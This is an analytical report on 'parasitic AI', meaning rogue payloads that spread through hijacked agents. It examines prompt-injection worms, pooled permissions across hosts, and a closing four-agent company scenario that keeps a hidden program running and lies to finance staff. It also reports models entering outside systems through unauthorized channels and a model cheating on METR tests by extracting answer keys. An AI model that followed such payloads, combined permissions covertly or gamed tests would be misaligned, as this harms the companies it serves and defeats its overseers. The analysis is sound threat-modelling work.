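# What a rogue AI without its own weights could accomplish through hijacked AI agents

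## What a parasitic AI is, and why it might have a ceiling

A parasitic AI is a rogue AI without a model of its own. It consists of text, called the payload, that states a goal and gives instructions for spreading. It works only when other people's AI agents read the payload and act on it, because the agents supply the reasoning, tools and passwords. An agent that has come to follow the payload is called a host.

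Since 2024, security researchers have built several components of a parasitic AI, such as instructions that spread from one email assistant to the next or from one document to another. The payloads in these instructions carry out short, fixed tasks. There is a simple argument that no payload could do much more, because it could reason only as well as its hosts, access only what they are allowed to access, and remember only what it had written down. How much of this argument is correct depends on details of how agents work.

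### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer fixed in training. Because the model can only produce text, the software around it, which engineers call the harness, carries out the actions it requests. If the model writes a request to search a mailbox, the harness runs the search and returns the results as text. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished.

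*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) divides an agent's work between the model, which infers and plans, and the harness, which provides prompts, memory, tools, credentials, approval rules and access to files and networks. Two agents with the same model can therefore differ enormously in what they can do. The same error of judgement could lead to a missed meeting if the agent has access to a calendar, or a deleted database if it has access to a company's cloud account. An agent's permission set is everything that its tools, credentials and budget allow it to do.

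A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. All the agent's information about the job has to fit there, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the emails and web pages it has opened, and its own notes. When the window is nearly full, many agents compact it by summarising what has gone before, as Willison explains in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. When the session (one run of the agent) ends, the harness discards the window. The weights have not changed, so the model has learned nothing from the work.

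An agent can seem to remember its user from last week because many harnesses save notes, preferences or a description of the agent's role in files and load them again later. The attack in *AgentWorm* (2026) uses a configuration file that the harness reloads at the start of every session. Agents also read and write in places they share with other agents, such as a code repository or a company wiki, so a note there can reach someone else's agent.

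### How outside text takes control

A model receives instructions and information in its context window as one stream of text. It has to distinguish its user's instructions from the text of a document the user asked about, and it sometimes mistakes one for the other. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the technique as a form of social engineering in which a third party misleads the model by placing malicious instructions in the conversation.

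How often prompt injection works depends heavily on the model and the attacker. OpenAI trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, against defender models that learn at the same time. *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios against the older GPT-5.1. Human attackers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and about 3.8% of a set that OpenAI classes as stronger. These are all OpenAI's own results, and they come from different tests, so the newer model's failure rates can't be compared directly with the 84%. OpenAI had already conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never go away entirely, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt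 injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

A low success rate may be enough for a parasite to spread. If agents opened a thousand infected documents and 3.8% of the hijacking attempts worked, the parasite would have 38 hosts.

An infection might begin with a payload in a market report on a public website. An employee asks an assistant to draft a briefing, and the assistant opens the report, which brings the payload into its context window. If the model treats the payload as instructions, it uses whatever tools it has to serve the payload's goal while drafting the briefing. It also copies the payload into something that will outlast the session, such as the briefing, an outgoing email or its own memory file. The harness wipes the context when the session ends, but a week later a colleague's agent uses the briefing as source material, and the cycle starts again in a new host,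 perhaps with a different model and different credentials.

### What researchers have shown so far

The best-known early case is Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) described in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. It targeted email assistants that look up old correspondence before answering a message. An infected email entered the store of correspondence, a later lookup brought it into the model's context, and the assistant's reply carried it to the next mailbox. The abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, separates three elements: the model repeats the injected text in its output, it does something malicious (sending spam or leaking personal data, in the tests), and it delivers the text to new agents. The abstract uses "payload" only for the malicious act, which is narrower than the word's meaning in this report.

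Morris II is now dated, and its successors work on more capable software. The worm in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) spread between different agent frameworks in production use through files that the agents keep between sessions, without requiring a human to click on anything.

The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy (2026) disclosed in *Context Collapse, Part 3* that Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant, could be made to spread hidden instructions from one document to another. He put instructions into a Word document in a form that human readers would not notice. When Copilot drafted a financial report from that document, it halved the figures and copied the hidden instructions into the new file. The new file could then infect whatever Copilot drafted from it, even after the original was gone. Copilot could also find an infected file unprompted while searching the user's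 cloud storage, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

Måløy reported the flaw on 6 March. Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March (Joos, 2026, *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*). In early April it shipped a new editing mode that stopped his original wording, but a reworded version got through. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and by the next day Måløy had defeated that fix too. He published his findings on 28 July, 144 days after his first report, but left out the text of the payload.

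The attack survived a software patch and a change of model, which suggests that a parasite need not depend on any one model. But it survived because Måløy rewrote it. The original document would have stopped spreading in April. A parasitic AI would need its hosts to notice, as Måløy did, that the old wording had failed, and to write a new version.

OpenAI published the latest evidence on 25 September 2026, in a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered them on 27 June, in simulated environments, after also training GPT-Red to make the target model repeat the injection in its own output. In the simplest success, an email led an assistant to include the entire message, with the injection, in its reply. In another simulation, the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying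 the injection into a file, and in a third it removed a security scan from a script that builds software. The targets were research versions of GPT-5.4-mini and, in a test with Slack messages, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's published examples show one agent making a copy, but do not show a chain of agents infecting one another. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had seen no sign of such injections in real incidents, or anywhere outside training environments.

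Each of these payloads specified in advance what the agent should do, and the agent did it. A fully parasitic AI would have an open-ended goal and leave its hosts to work out the steps. No such case appears in this evidence. Matsuoka searched the public record up to 5 August 2026 for a different scenario, in which dormant instructions reach many agents, activate on a signal and cause correlated destruction. He found examples of each component but no case of the whole sequence. His scenario is less demanding for the hosts than pursuing an open-ended goal, because the plan never has to change.

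The summer's agent incidents do not fill the gap. OpenAI reported that, during cybersecurity evaluations, several of its models communicated through unauthorized channels and entered other companies' systems. But OpenAI itself was operating those models, and Cross distinguishes that episode from attacks in which untrusted text steers an agent.

### A worm with weights, and personas without agents

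*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that lives "parasitically" on the machines it compromises. The word can be confusing, because the worm steals hardware but runs its own model. The researchers, based largely at the University of Toronto, gave it an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The worm breaks into computers through security flaws. Where it finds a suitable processor, it installs a copy of the model, which then does the reasoning for copies of the worm on weaker devices. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines and produced up to seven generations of copies. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Mogensen (2026) covered it in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer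 worm*.

The Toronto worm and a parasitic AI have nearly opposite strengths. The worm carries its own model, which no AI company can switch off or retrain, but it needs exploitable machines with processors powerful enough to run that model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) concerns the same kind of threat, which can spread more easily as open-weight models get smaller and better. A parasitic AI doesn't need to find such hardware. It can spread through a paragraph in a shared file and do its reasoning on someone else's account. However, it depends on the host's model, which whoever maintains it can retrain or switch off.

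In 2025, "parasitic AI" also became a name for certain chatbot personas, often mystical in tone, that spread when users shared the personas' texts with other people, who tried them in their own chatbots. Those personas rely on human belief and attention to spread, but a payload that moves from agent to agent can spread even if no human is persuaded of anything.

### The argument for a ceiling

With the subject narrowed in this way, the case for a low ceiling has four premises.

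1. A parasitic AI reasons no better than its hosts' models.
2. It acts only within its hosts' permissions.
3. It keeps nothing between sessions except what a host has written down.
4. A long-horizon strategy, a course of action with many dependent steps over more than one session and revisions along the way, needs a continuous mind that holds the plan.

It follows that a parasitic AI cannot pursue a long-horizon strategy. This conclusion depends on two premises together: the AI loses its memory, and a long plan needs a continuous mind. Limits on reasoning and permissions cap how good or how damaging any single step can be, but a mediocre planner with modest powers could still follow a plan for months.

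The premise about permissions underlies a whole school of security design. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* assumes that strangers will mislead an agent, as they mislead a customer-service worker who can give refunds, and concludes that the agent's capabilities need limits. Help Net Security reports a test in which such a limit held. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its aims: it cut the price of one item, listed an expensive item cheaply and cancelled another customer's order. The prices fell to 50 cents, the minimum allowed, and no further. But the permission to cancel orders was still open to misuse, since the owner presumably never meant one customer to use it against another. An agent good at hacking may also expand its permissions, as OpenAI's models did in the summer when they exploited flaws in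 shared infrastructure to gain internet access.

A parasite's hosts do all of its reasoning, so it seems almost by definition unable to reason better than they do. But how well a model performs depends partly on the information it has. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier researchers underrated small models, which lacked information more than judgement. When the harness gave the Toronto worm's model the right facts at the right moment, the model could complete attacks that such models usually fail. A parasite does not choose its host's harness, but its payload can carry information, which might lift the host somewhat above its usual level. How far is an open question, and every line of payload also takes up room in the context window.

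Only what a host has written down survives a session, but that can include the goal, the steps taken so far, and the reasons for abandoning an earlier approach. Written memory can also affect what a host trusts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) documents an attack in which an agent had stored an injected goal in its memory file. When the agent later checked outside text against that file, it accepted text it would otherwise have rejected, because the file already contained the same goal.

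The argument therefore depends on a strong version of its last premise, that a series of different agents, each reading a written plan afresh, cannot do the work of a single agent that remembers. Human institutions make this doubtful. A hospital ward can treat a patient for weeks even though every nurse goes home after a shift, because the nurses leave handover notes. The Toronto worm is a closer comparison. Its reasoning consisted of many separate calls to a model, each with its own prompt, and a memory module saved discoveries between them. It kept up a campaign of dependent steps for seven days without an unbroken train of thought.

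Neither comparison settles the question for a parasite. Nurses share training and a purpose, and nobody else is giving them a different job at the same time. The Toronto researchers designed their worm's memory for its task and let it run on machines the worm controlled. A parasite's host works for its own user, under a harness someone else configured, and its owner may delete the notes at any moment. The host may also misread the notes. When each host summarises the plan in its own words for the next, small changes add up, and after enough copies the goal may have changed. This drift is the best support for the premise about a continuous mind.

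### Whose ceiling?

A parasite's "ceiling" can mean what its typical (median) host could achieve for it working alone, what the best host it has reached could achieve alone, or what all its hosts could achieve together, which no single host's ability determines. The argument does not apply equally to all three.

The argument is close to correct for a typical host. An ordinary office assistant that opens one infected email can read and send messages from one account, its user will probably glance at the result, and any plan it forms is lost when the session ends unless it makes a note. The demonstrations so far fit this description well. Halving the figures in a report could do real harm to a company, but the assistant needs no foresight to do it.

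A parasite's best host may be far more useful than its typical one, and the parasite can reach it by chance. If a share *p* of agents holds some valuable permission, and the parasite infects agents at random, the chance that at least one of *n* hosts holds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 63% with a hundred hosts and 95% with three hundred. Matsuoka likewise points out that an agent that can only draft text cannot destroy anything, but it can remain a carrier until the payload reaches an agent with access to a company's servers.

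Infections are not random, however. OpenAI's figures suggest that recently trained models resist injection far better than older ones, and sensible owners put the most careful controls on their most powerful agents. A parasite's hosts would then be weaker than agents in general, and its best host would be much weaker than the best agent in existence. But a determined attacker may still find a way into a better model. Copilot for Word remained vulnerable after it moved to a newer one.

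The dispute is sharpest over what the whole population of hosts could do. A purchase may require one agent to place the order and another to approve it. Neither agent could then commit fraud alone, but a parasite in both could. Hosts that share a data store can also leave notes for one another, and a population can try many approaches while a single host tries one. A sceptic can reply that hosts have no reliable way of finding each other, that more copies mean more drift, and that every additional host is another chance for someone to notice.

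Matsuoka's model of spread shows that an infection can grow across a population of agents even if it would die out within each class of agent alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two classes, email assistants and coding agents, and that each infected agent passes the payload to an average of 0.5 others in its own class. Within either class alone, each generation would be half the size of the last, and the infection would die out. If each infected agent also infects an average of 0.6 agents in the other class, it produces 1.1 new infections in total, and the infection grows. Matsuoka's own example, also with assumed values, has a growth factor of 1.092, which falls to 0.381 under controls that isolate agents from outside contacts and restrict their persistent files. His result concerns only spread, which is easier than coordinating the infected agents. An infection can grow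 by copying the same text, but a strategy has to change as events unfold, and hosts that have never been in contact would have to learn of the change and act on the same version.

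## The hosts' intelligence: can many models outthink the best one?

A parasitic AI relies on its hosts' models for every inference, so no single step of its reasoning can be better than what the best model it has reached would produce from the same text. The text matters because the right facts can help a weak model perform better, as they did in the Toronto worm. Which model is best also depends on the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra holds the record on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. On the software engineering version, it scores 164 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A parasite with hosts running each model could in principle give each problem to the stronger one and do slightly better overall than either model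 alone.

This limit applies to single steps, but the result of many steps can be more impressive than any one of them. A student may be able to check every line of a long proof that they could never have found. The premise puts a low limit on what a parasite can accomplish only if many steps by ordinary hosts cannot add up to more than the best host could do alone.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass human minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes them as follows. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't. The distinction is just as useful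 when we compare a mind with a parasite's best host instead of a human.

A population of hosts could clearly supply collective superintelligence. It would supply speed only in a limited sense, because a hundred hosts can finish a hundred jobs sooner but none of them thinks any faster. The reading group's example is looking up a fact on the internet, which ten people working in parallel would do only a bit faster than one. Quality is the hardest kind to get by adding hosts, because if no host can grasp an idea, more hosts of the same kind don't obviously help. Bostrom thought that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, but for a parasite this would mean getting its hosts to train a better model. It would then have its own weights and no longer be a parasite.

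### Trying many times

The simplest way for many models to outperform the best one is to make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the same formula as for finding a host with a rare permission. With *p* at 5% and fifty attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 92%, so fifty poor hosts could find an answer about as reliably as one excellent host.

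But those fifty attempts would produce, on average, only two or three right answers. If the parasite can't tell which they are and picks an answer at random, its chance of being right is still 5%. It can test some answers directly, by running a program or trying a password. It has no such test for whether a plan will still make sense in a month, or whether an email has made its reader suspicious.

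Models are also weaker judges where no automatic test exists. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, recently asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If every evaluation design was poor, producing more would not have helped much, and a model that can't score an argument well is a doubtful choice for picking the best of fifty attempts.

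Voting can sometimes replace a test. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports figures from an earlier study of 14 model-benchmark combinations. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, while the most common answer among five attempts was right 74.7% of the time. Voting works when the right answer is more common than any particular mistake. At a success rate of 5% it will usually fail, because one common mistake is enough to outvote the right answer.

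The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently, which is often untrue. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each mixed task, its average success rate across all the tasks would also be 50%. If every task had that 50% chance, six independent attempts at each would solve 98% of them. With METR's pattern, six attempts at each would solve only about 66%.

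Some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" failed may still be possible, though. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 5% chance of success on each run would fail all six 74% of the time. A parasite with hundreds of attempts might complete some of these tasks, if it could recognise which attempts had succeeded.

Using different models should make the attempts more independent, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers given by pairs of models. One model from Google and another from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors tended to coincide. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 older models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, most with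 ten options. There were 160 questions that every model got wrong, and on one of those they all chose the same wrong option. Open-ended work leaves more ways to be wrong than a multiple-choice test, so these figures may exaggerate how similar real hosts' mistakes would be.

Failed attempts can also expose the parasite. If each one had, say, a 2% chance of attracting an owner's attention, the chance of at least one being noticed in fifty attempts would be 64%. Repetition is therefore most useful to a parasite for work it can test privately, such as writing a program, and least useful for actions that other people see.

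### Teams against single agents

Hosts that communicate can divide a job or correct mistakes instead of just repeating one another's attempts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps by running each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget. In an independent team, the agents never talk, and a final step only joins their answers together. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns and checks the work. The members of a decentralised team debate as equals, and a hybrid team combines a coordinator with some direct discussion. The table gives average success rates on six kinds of task.

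| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% |

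The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One could read a company's official filings while another searched the news and a third looked at the company's operations. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, move the materials, craft the object. The teams split this work into separate jobs, including one for checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up their budget on messages. Independent teams did worst, with a success rate of 17%. Averaged across all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

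Some of the work in a long-horizon strategy, such as gathering facts about fifty companies, would divide well among hosts, but deciding what to do next after last week's failure would not. Because such a strategy has many steps that depend on earlier ones, the Minecraft result is a bad sign for any parasite that would need a group of hosts to make each decision.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They treat this pattern as tentative because the statistical evidence comes from only six benchmarks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model of group discussion offers a plausible mechanism. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a* and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*, so the group's accuracy moves towards *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%,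 accuracy moves towards 67%, which means discussion helps agents that start at 50% and hurts agents that start at 80%.

Studies from 2026 mostly agree that a team's lead over a single agent shrinks or disappears when both get the same resources. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave both the same number of thinking tokens, the word fragments a model writes while it reasons. Single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower, on average, than single agents with several attempts or an equal budget. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single agent's one attempt, the team lost its lead when the single agent got repeated attempts.

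These comparisons are harsher than a parasite's real situation, because each new host brings its own computing budget, paid for by its owner, so the hosts don't have to share one. A parasite would benefit if many hosts, each with a full budget, could beat one. In the study with 14 combinations of model and benchmark, five debating agents reached 71.5%, against 67.0% for a single attempt. The extra computing helped, although a plain vote on the agents' first answers would have done better than the debate. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gave a team two to three times the computing of a single agent, and both scored 73.9%.

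A test by METR suggests that there are also limits to what money alone can achieve. Six models each had up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimates of how much an agent could spend before human labour became the better value, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. Value for money may not matter to a parasite that spends other people's money, but how little the models achieved would. GPT-5 made no real progress, and Claude Opus 4.8 managed an improvement of about 1.5%.

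Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of its context window. A host could easily be such an agent, because its window must hold its owner's instructions and documents as well as the parasite's problem. Splitting the problem among hosts might then help even where it would not help a dedicated agent.

Hosts also know different things, because they work for different owners. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that agents cannot gain information by talking if their separate evidence adds nothing to what they all already know. When it does add something, pooling it can help a great deal. If three hosts each hold one random whole number and need to know whether the sum is odd or even, any two of them can only guess, but all three together can work it out. In practice, agents may fail to pool what they know. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for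 multiple-choice questions among agents running an open-weight model, the debating agents scored below the 25% expected from guessing. This is one experiment with one model, but it shows that a group can hold the evidence it needs without any member finding the answer.

These experiments used small groups, so they provide little direct evidence about hundreds of hosts. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents and found that one weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each when there were about eight of them, although token use does not measure success. The work of conversing also grows quickly with team size. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts about 157 turns of reasoning for a team of ten, compared with seven for one agent. A large parasite would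 probably get more from hosts that work apart and occasionally share a result than from hosts in constant discussion.

### Strong hosts and weak hosts

Newer models tend to resist injection better, so a parasite might have many weak hosts and only a few strong ones. It would benefit greatly if the strong hosts could plan for the weak ones.

Kim and colleagues' experiments with mixed teams are discouraging for this idea. On web research, centralised teams with strong workers outperformed those with a strong coordinator and weaker workers, whichever of the three companies' models were used. Among Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% for an all-strong team. In a further trial of 13 mixed teams, the centralised ones scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than comparable teams of strong models. Decentralised ones scored 2 points higher,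 mostly because of their stronger members. A clever coordinator apparently can't make up for workers that search badly or misread what they find.

However, a parasite with few strong hosts can't form an all-strong team. Its weak hosts can either follow a strong host's plan or rely on their own ideas, and these results don't show which works better. The Toronto worm's small model is some evidence that guidance helps.

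*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop employee who stops someone from stealing chewing gum, reacting no more slowly than an individual defending their own gum. The company may have spent months on the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, but it does no further thinking during the theft. A strong host could similarly help weak hosts by working out in advance what they should do in the situations it expects. If something else happens, a weak host has only its own judgement, unless it can wait for new instructions.

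### When owners upgrade

Even if a parasite can't think better than its best host, that limit rises as owners replace old models with better ones, which AI companies spend billions of dollars developing. A payload that still works after the switch will run on the better model without any effort by the parasite.

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how fast the limit has risen. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that it completes half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder) reports that Claude Mythos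 Preview later reached at least 16 hours.

Adding hosts doesn't raise this number the way a better model does. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. More hosts let a parasite do more tasks at once, but to do longer ones it needs better models or a way to pass a long task between hosts without losing the context.

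METR warns against reading its longest horizons too precisely. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and it calls all measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used, in which only five of 228 tasks were that long. The problem was worse for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR treats these attempts, and METR trusts neither figure. A parasite would not object to cheating as such, but an agent that finds a test's answer key has not shown that it can complete tasks that have none.

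The tasks are also tidier than most of what a parasite would need to do. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do on real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Deceiving people for weeks inside an unfamiliar company is messier than most research, so a parasite's useful horizon is probably well below the headline figures. METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding, according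 to Newsroom America.

The best models may now be improving faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. The models behind much of the speed-up were internal to Anthropic, so an ordinary parasite could not use them until Anthropic released them and owners adopted them.

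A parasite can also lose a host when the host's model is upgraded. When Microsoft changed the model behind Copilot for Word, a parasite there that could not rewrite its own payload might have lost every copy on the same day. If newer models keep getting harder to hijack, the remaining hosts will increasingly be those whose owners never upgraded. The limit on a parasite's intelligence would then rise more slowly than the intelligence of the best models, and could even fall if the parasite's payload never changes.

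## Tools and credentials: what the hosts' combined permissions allow

The second premise of the ceiling argument is that a parasitic AI acts only within its hosts' permissions. This is nearly true by definition for any single action, since an agent that can't open the payroll database can't open it for a parasite either. But the premise doesn't establish how much a group of hosts can do together, and owners who set permissions one agent at a time may never work that out.

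An agent's permissions cover more than which tools it has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels at which a company can limit an agent: which tools it can see, whether it may use a tool at the current step, what it may put in the request (such as the amount of a payment), how much data comes back, and how much authority it may hand to another agent. Two agents with the same payment tool have very different permissions if one can pay only $50 to a known supplier and the other can pay any sum to anyone.

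It is hard to list everything hijacked agents could do with general-purpose tools, because an agent with a browser can do roughly whatever its user's logged-in accounts allow. *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* (Ma, 2026) quotes the security company Palo Alto Networks as saying that OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, needs access to the user's passwords, browser history and every file on the system to work as designed.

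### Borrowed authority

A parasite doesn't have to steal a permission that its host already holds. Security engineers would call the host a confused deputy, which is a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate authority for them.

The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging information, and the compiler overwrote it.

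The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the operating system allowed the change because the compiler did. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the customer's, and no way to keep them separate. He proposed using capabilities, objects that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The customer would then have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he could not have chosen the billing file because he had no capability for it.

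An agent confuses authority in a similar way, because its owner's request and a stranger's text arrive in the same context window. If the harness checks only whether the agent is permitted to take an action, it will approve permitted actions even when the stranger chose them. A parasite that controls an agent's instructions can choose among all the agent's tools, whereas Tymshare's customer could choose only which file the compiler would damage. The limit in the second premise is therefore everything the host *can* do, including things its owner would never ask for.

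Accounts and automated software often have far more permissions than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, though agents may inherit access from accounts and workflows like these. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code, and confirmed that 6,590 of them (just under 10%) took actions beyond what the user's task required. This share is much lower than the workflow figure partly because it counts skills that took excessive actions, while the workflow figure counts permissions that may sit unused, but a rogue AI that hijacked an agent could use both.

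### The lethal trifecta

Some permissions allow little harm until one agent holds them together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can place a prompt injection in the untrusted content that tells the agent to collect the private data and send it to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

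OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which arrived in June 2026, restricts the third part of the lethal trifecta, external communication, by limiting outgoing network requests. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed it because the restriction doesn't depend on an AI's judgement, which an attacker might subvert. But Lockdown Mode doesn't keep prompt injections out of the context window. A rogue AI that had hijacked such an agent would struggle to send a stolen file to an outsider, but it could still falsify the report the user reads.

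Palo Alto Networks counts persistent memory as a fourth risk, Ma reports. Without memory, the dangerous permissions have to be used together in one session. An agent with memory might read hostile text on Monday, store part of it, and act on it on Thursday, when its owner gives it a confidential file. The company warns that fragments that each look harmless when stored could later combine into a set of instructions.

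If agents can write to one another, the three permissions don't need to belong to the same agent. Lee and Tiwari (2024) demonstrated this in *Prompt Infection* with simulated teams of agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stealing invented personal data from a file took three agents: one that read an infected document, one that had access to the file, and one that could write code. The payload included a space for notes, where the second agent could add the data before passing it to the third, which wrote code to send it out.

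The attack was about 20% less successful when each agent saw only part of the message history, because a single uninfected agent could then stop the infection from spreading. Copying the payload also interfered with the theft, and in the larger teams that shared all their messages, a simpler injection that did not replicate stole data more successfully. The models are now old, and the payload told each kind of agent in advance what to do. The experiment therefore shows that infected agents can pool their permissions when someone has planned how, but not whether they could find a useful combination themselves.

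### Four hosts in one company

Suppose a parasite has infected four agents at the same company. The mail agent reads and sends email for a manager. The coding agent writes to the repository that holds the code for one of the company's products. The payments agent can pay only approved suppliers, up to $500 per bill and $2,000 a day. The cloud agent manages servers that the company rents, on prepaid credit, from one of those suppliers.

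| Host | What it can do alone | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Read the manager's correspondence and write in her name | Money and servers |
| Coding agent | Damage the product or add a hidden function | A server of its own to run a program on |
| Payments agent | Waste $2,000 a day on real suppliers | New payees and larger payments |
| Cloud agent | Delete servers, copy their data or start new ones | More credit when the balance runs out |

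If the agents can't communicate, the parasite has four separate opportunities to do damage. But if all four can read and write the same company wiki, they can together keep a program running that none could keep running alone, while each stays within its permissions. The coding agent writes the program, and the cloud agent runs it on a new server. The payments agent buys more credit, and when someone in finance asks about the bill, the mail agent replies that the manager approved it. The program keeps running after all four sessions have ended.

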